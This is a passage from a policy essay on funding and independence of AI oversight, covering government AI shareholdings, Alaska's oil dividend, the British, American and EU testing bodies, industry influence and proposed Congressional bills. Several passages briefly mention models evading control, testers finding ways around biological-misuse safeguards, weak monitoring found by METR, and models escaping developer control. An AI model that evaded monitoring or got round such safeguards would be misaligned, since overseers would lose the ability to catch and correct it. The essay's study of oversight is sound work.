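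The effect on safety rules is harder to predict because a government has much more at stake than its shares. Suppose releasing a model would add $50 billion to its developer's value but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, while a government with a 5 percent shareholding would gain $2.5 billion. A government that weighed both would stop the release. The shares would distort the decision only if officials focused more on the $2.5 billion than on the expected damage. They might do so because the gain would show up in the share price the same day, while the damage would probably never happen.

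Companies might also give governments shares in return for protection. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that a fund would shield AI companies from regulation and competition. The timing of OpenAI's offer fits this suspicion, since the offer became public about a week after OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Days before that delay, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order. But if Altman had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year, these measures cannot explain where it came from. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations also mentions government contracts as a possible motive, alongside Altman's explanation that the public should share in the gains.

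Giving a government shares would be an expensive way for an AI company to protect itself from a moderate rule. Giving away 5 percent of a company costs its owners 5 percent of its value. If they fear a rule that would cut that value by 10 percent, the gift pays off only if it makes the rule about 50 percentage points less likely. For an order that would halve the value, a reduction of about 10 points is enough. Giving shares is therefore most attractive to a company that expects severe restrictions, which are the ones a government would most need to be free to impose. OpenAI wants its competitors to give shares too, which would also spare it from bearing the cost alone.

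Sanders tries to prevent one kind of protection by forbidding the fund to rescue failing AI companies. That rule binds only the fund. Congress, whose voters would receive $1,000 a year from the fund, could still pay for a rescue with other money.

### Non-voting shares, independent managers and wider holdings

Non-voting shares would stop politicians from using a company's board to reward friends or hire supporters. But the government would still have a financial conflict of interest, because a safety rule that reduces profits would lower the value of non-voting shares as much as voting ones. The public would also give up the main benefit that Sanders wants.

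Independent managers could help more. Members of Sanders's commission would have to sell any AI shares, could not have worked for a covered AI company in the previous two years, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, since Trump has dismissed members of several commissions whose laws contained similar wording. Truly independent managers could vote without pressure from the White House. But Congress would still spend the fund's payouts and write the rules for AI, so separation has the same limits here as in offshore drilling.

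A government has little to gain from protecting any one company if it spreads its investments across many. Norway's oil fund, for example, invests more than $2 trillion in thousands of companies around the world. Bearer-Friend and Polcz likewise argue that small stakes spread evenly across the AI sector carry less risk of corruption than large stakes in a few companies. Spreading stakes evenly would remove the incentive to favor one developer over another, but the government would still have an incentive to favor all developers over the public, because a sector-wide safety rule would lower the value of every share it held.

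Holding shares in the whole stock market would reduce that second problem but not eliminate it. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If a rule cut the value of all seven by a tenth, a fund that held the index would lose about 3 percent, while a fund that held only AI companies would lose about 10 percent. The index fund would also own banks, hospitals and airlines, which would be worth more if the rule prevented an AI accident that might harm them.

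Norway paid for its broad holdings with oil money. The US government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy similarly broad holdings, and AI companies are offering only their own shares. The government could accept those shares and gradually exchange them for shares in other companies. OpenAI's proposed fund would already be somewhat broader than Sanders's, since it would also invest in companies that use AI.

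### Alaska's oil dividend

Supporters of AI funds often cite Alaska, which has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaska's constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now has over $89 billion in assets. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposed an AI version of the dividend before any politician did.

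Alaskans have resisted attempts to divert this money. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and 83 percent said no. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 and abandoned his reelection campaign two years later. A candidate who promised larger payments won the office. This fits Paler's finding in Indonesia that people watch public money more closely when they feel it belongs to them. But Alaskans watch the fund more closely than the rest of the budget, and the earnings that pay for the dividend are also needed for schools and state agencies.

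Alaskans' record on the oil industry is mixed. In 1989, seven years after they began receiving dividends, the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and lawmakers then tightened rules on tankers and spill prevention. Lawmakers also raised oil taxes in 2007, and the next year the state added $1,200 to each dividend. But in 2014 voters narrowly kept a law that had cut oil taxes, and in 2020 about 58 percent rejected a tax increase on the largest oil fields.

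It is hard to blame the dividend for those two votes. Oil companies paid for large campaigns against both measures, and many Alaskans work in the industry or depend on public services funded by its taxes. The 2020 tax would also have helped the state afford dividends, so voters who cared only about their checks had reason to support it. Nearly everyone in the state receives the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with a similar group of Alaskans who don't.

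Alaska's fund also differs from the AI plans in that it invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. A rule that costs an oil company money therefore hardly affects the fund's earnings, which probably makes Alaska's voters more willing to regulate oil. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. If a safety rule cut their value by a tenth, a payment of $1,000 would fall by about $100, or $400 for a family of four. Alaskans' payments have fallen by much more, including by almost $2,000 per person between 2022 and 2023, but they could not blame a safety rule for that drop. An AI company that opposed a safety rule could tell every household in the country how much money the rule would take from its payments.

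## The British and American AI testing institutes: staff, money and access

A government that taxes AI developers, or owns part of them, still needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Britain and the United States each have a public institute to test for this. The American institute receives $10 million a year from a government that collects about $5 trillion, so a shortage of tax revenue cannot explain why it is so small. Both institutes can test only what developers agree to show them.

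### What the three offices can do

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test whether models help with cyberattacks, whether their safeguards hold, and whether they could evade attempts to control them. It has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing hardware worth over £1.5 billion.

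The American institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mainly develops technical standards.

Neither institute can fine a developer, force it to hand over a model, or stop a release, but the EU's AI Office has had these powers since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models for its own tests, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.5 billion.

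| | British institute | American center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Enough money for fewer than 30 | More than 125 in all |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it fine a developer or stop a release? | No | No | Yes |

The EU has the strongest powers but not the most testers. Only some of the AI Office's employees work on the safety of the most capable models, and in 2025 the office offered outside contractors about €9 million to help build and run tests. Britain has strong technical staff but no legal power over the companies they study.

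### Why the American center is so small

The center's $10 million is about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, according to the figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more funding. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's 2026 budget at $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The White House has requested $27 million for the center for 2027.

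The president's science adviser told Congress in January that the center could use more money, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved Obernolte's bill in June to give the center a basis in law and authorize its funding. In November the center still had $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

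Britain spends £66 million a year on testing AI, about 0.005 percent of its public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of the $7 trillion American federal budget would be about $350 million, 35 times what the American government spends on testing now. IFP puts the equivalent American figure at $850 million a year, which looks too high.

| | Amount | Percent of yearly US federal revenue |
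|---|---|---|
| The center's budget from Congress | $10 million | 0.0002 |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 0.0005 |
| IFP's estimate of what the center needs | $84 million | 0.002 |
| Early AI-industry money for the 2026 elections | $210 million | 0.004 |
| Data-center spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 | $700 billion | 14 |

The largest cloud companies spend $84 million on data centers in a little over an hour.

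The election money comes from three sources. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The companies had different aims, but their early contributions totaled 21 times the center's yearly budget. Direct lobbying cost much less. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government, and Meta spent about $26 million.

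### Could oversight survive a large fall in revenue?

IFP's $84 million plan assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. Under its formula, the money would pay for roughly 185 people and less than $6 million of computing power. Both the cost per employee and the computing budget may be far too low. AI developers' salaries could push up the government's, and testing a model that works on its own for days takes much more computing power than asking it questions.

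If the hypothetical agency had to pay its thousand specialists $1.5 million each and needed a hundred times as much computing power as IFP assumes, it would cost about $2.1 billion a year, or 0.04 percent of federal revenue. If AI then halved that revenue, the share would be 0.08 percent, which the United States could easily pay. The same agency would cost only about 0.13 percent of today's revenue in Britain, but about 1.7 percent of all tax receipts in Ireland. A country of Ireland's size would have to share the cost with others, as EU members do with the AI Office.

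Whether a government can afford oversight is therefore a poor guide to whether that oversight will last. If a budget crisis led to a 10 percent cut everywhere, the American center, which has fewer than 30 people, would lose about three. A new agency with little voter support is also easy to cut further. The center has stayed small while federal revenue was high, which suggests that its budget depends much more on whether politicians want it than on how much money they have.

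### Pay and the people who move

Government pay rules may be a bigger obstacle to hiring than the total budget. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, although NIST can pay some senior scientists more. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

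Britain has nevertheless hired people who could earn much more elsewhere. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay for work they think is important, at least for a few years. The institute also lets them use large computers and study unreleased models, which helps it recruit.

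People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British one, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though there is no evidence that either Kelly or Sunak went easy on a developer while in office. Banning the institutes from hiring developers' staff would do more harm than good, because developers employ so many of the people who understand the newest models. The government would lose less expertise by making officials wait before joining a developer, though this would also put off some recruits.

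Money alone would not solve the American center's staffing problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the center.

### Testing by permission

Voluntary access can work well. In 2025 OpenAI let both institutes test ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a web browser on its own. The American testers found two security flaws that together would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI gave the British testers versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and the testers submitted more than a dozen reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse. A regulator that had to go to court for the same access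 might have waited months longer to get it.

The same arrangement lets a company give less access when it is in a hurry. Google confirmed to TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing the model in March 2025. The British government could object but had no power to penalize the company.

The American government has found other ways to pressure developers. In the summer of 2026, for example, it got Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back models. It can evidently stop a release without having many people who can judge whether it should, so officials may block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

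Outsiders can no longer check the center's conclusions either, because it has stopped publishing them. Reports that it had been ordered to stop prompted Senator Budd's office to write to two White House officials in June (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" but did not explain how his administration would monitor it.

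The center has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials will work for the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or suppress test results to please the industry. Others think a center close to the president would get more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. There is no visible sign that fear of losing tax revenue played a part, and an independent budget would not stop a president from moving the center's staff.

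### What METR could and could not see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review in October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

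METR based its judgment partly on material that Anthropic supplied but left out of the public report. Some of that material led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving outsiders private access. Anthropic also deserves credit for choosing to show METR unflattering evidence.

An outside reviewer who sees only what the company hands over cannot tell what is missing, and more skill or money at METR would not change that. METR was not confident that its review methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The company could show less next time, when its models are more capable and the review's findings matter more.

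Governments have even more to learn about the newest models. According to IFP, competition keeps much of the knowledge about these models secret, and policymakers get infrequent, "sanitized" briefings. Officials could learn from token tax records how much a model is used, but not what it can do.

Governments also rely on companies for tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. Scale AI built it, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The test may be good, but the center needs enough chemists of its own to check it.

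### How companies influence AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States and how the industry might bring them about. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent, weak or focused on the wrong goals.

| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
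|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss some problems and ignore others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control over what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works. The interviews also can't establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. But the list is useful because several of the channels need little money. A developer that understands its models better than anyone in government will often be the first to explain a problem to officials, who may adopt its view without any pressure.

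In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, described similar advantages in how the EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose models. They found that developers attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants had far less direct contact. Some of this access had a practical reason, since only developers knew which rules they could carry out, but the drafters had few ways to check a developer's claim that a rule was impossible.

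In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of an AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

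*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft contained the proposals it had advocated openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after the criticism. Companies in every industry draft bills, and members of Congress can ignore them, but a Congress with few technical staff of its own is more likely to start from a company's text. Critics were able to object to this draft only because someone leaked it.

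### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most capable AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

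| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Power over releases | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | Developers need approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |
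| Distinctive feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | A licensing system | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most, though it is only a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, so officials could learn about a dangerous model before its release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three with support from both parties.

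Its main weakness is that most of the measures would take 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. The regulator would also need far more money than the existing center has. Ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $21 million a year at IFP's rates, twice the center's present budget, not including computing power.

The FRONTIER Act has already lost some support. The original July version, which Obernolte sponsored, would have replaced differing state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not joined it.

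### Inspectors inside the company or auditors from outside

Other industries have had resident inspectors for decades. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, cites banks, nuclear plants, and weapons factories, where the Pentagon stations staff to watch the work as it happens. In an AI company, a resident evaluator could ask an engineer why a test failed, or notice that a model was already doing research, without waiting for the company to report it.

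Inspectors who work among the people they inspect can also come to share their views. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim reported in 2009 that examiners stationed at large banks were too deferential to the bankers, and one employee recalled seeing this begin within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to a different plant after at most seven years. An AI regulator could rotate its evaluators much more often, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

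The other two bills would rely on independent organizations. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, insisted that monitors must be truly independent. Their independence depends a good deal on who picks and pays them. The White House has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A conflict of interest would remain, because an evaluator who reports bad results may not be hired again.

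Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

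A model's dangerous abilities are much harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking an AI audit would take real expertise. But Congress could cheaply copy the rest of the design by having developers pay into a fund and letting the regulator choose the auditor.

### What drug fees suggest about paying for regulators

Fees could also fund the regulator, which would protect it from a fall in tax revenue. If five developers equally shared the $84 million that IFP recommends, each would pay about $17 million a year, roughly what OpenAI takes in every three hours.

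The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest record with such fees. Since 1992 it has charged companies to review new drugs, and a full application now costs about $4.7 million whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Fees from all the industries it regulates make up nearly half its budget. The FDA used the drug fees to hire many more reviewers, and the time it took to approve a standard new drug fell by about half within a decade.

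In return, the companies negotiate with the FDA every five years over targets for how fast it will work. The agency usually aims to finish a standard review within ten months. Daniel Carpenter, one of the two scholars behind the strict test for capture, and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

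Faster reviews also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while any extra safety problems led to the loss of at most 56,000. So the fees probably did more good than harm, even if the deadlines made some decisions worse. The same arrangement might work less well for an AI regulator, because one serious accident could outweigh the benefit of many early releases. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, either, whereas the FDA can take a bad drug off the market.

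The danger in the FDA's fee system seems to come more from the deadlines than from the source of the money. An AI law could require developers to pay a fixed fee and let the regulator finish its tests before a model's release, however long they took. Developers would resist that, since a month's delay can cost them far more than $17 million. The law should also let the regulator spend the fees on monitoring models after release. For the first ten years of its fee system, the FDA could not use drug fees to monitor the safety of medicines already on sale.

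Fees also make a regulator dependent on Congress and on the companies that pay them. Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and when the renewal was late in 2022, the agency warned that thousands of employees might lose their jobs. AI developers could use such a deadline to demand weaker rules. A regulator funded by equal fees from only five companies would also lose a fifth of its fee income if one of them left or failed. A permanent fee and a reserve worth a year's spending would reduce both risks. That reserve would be $84 million for the center IFP describes.
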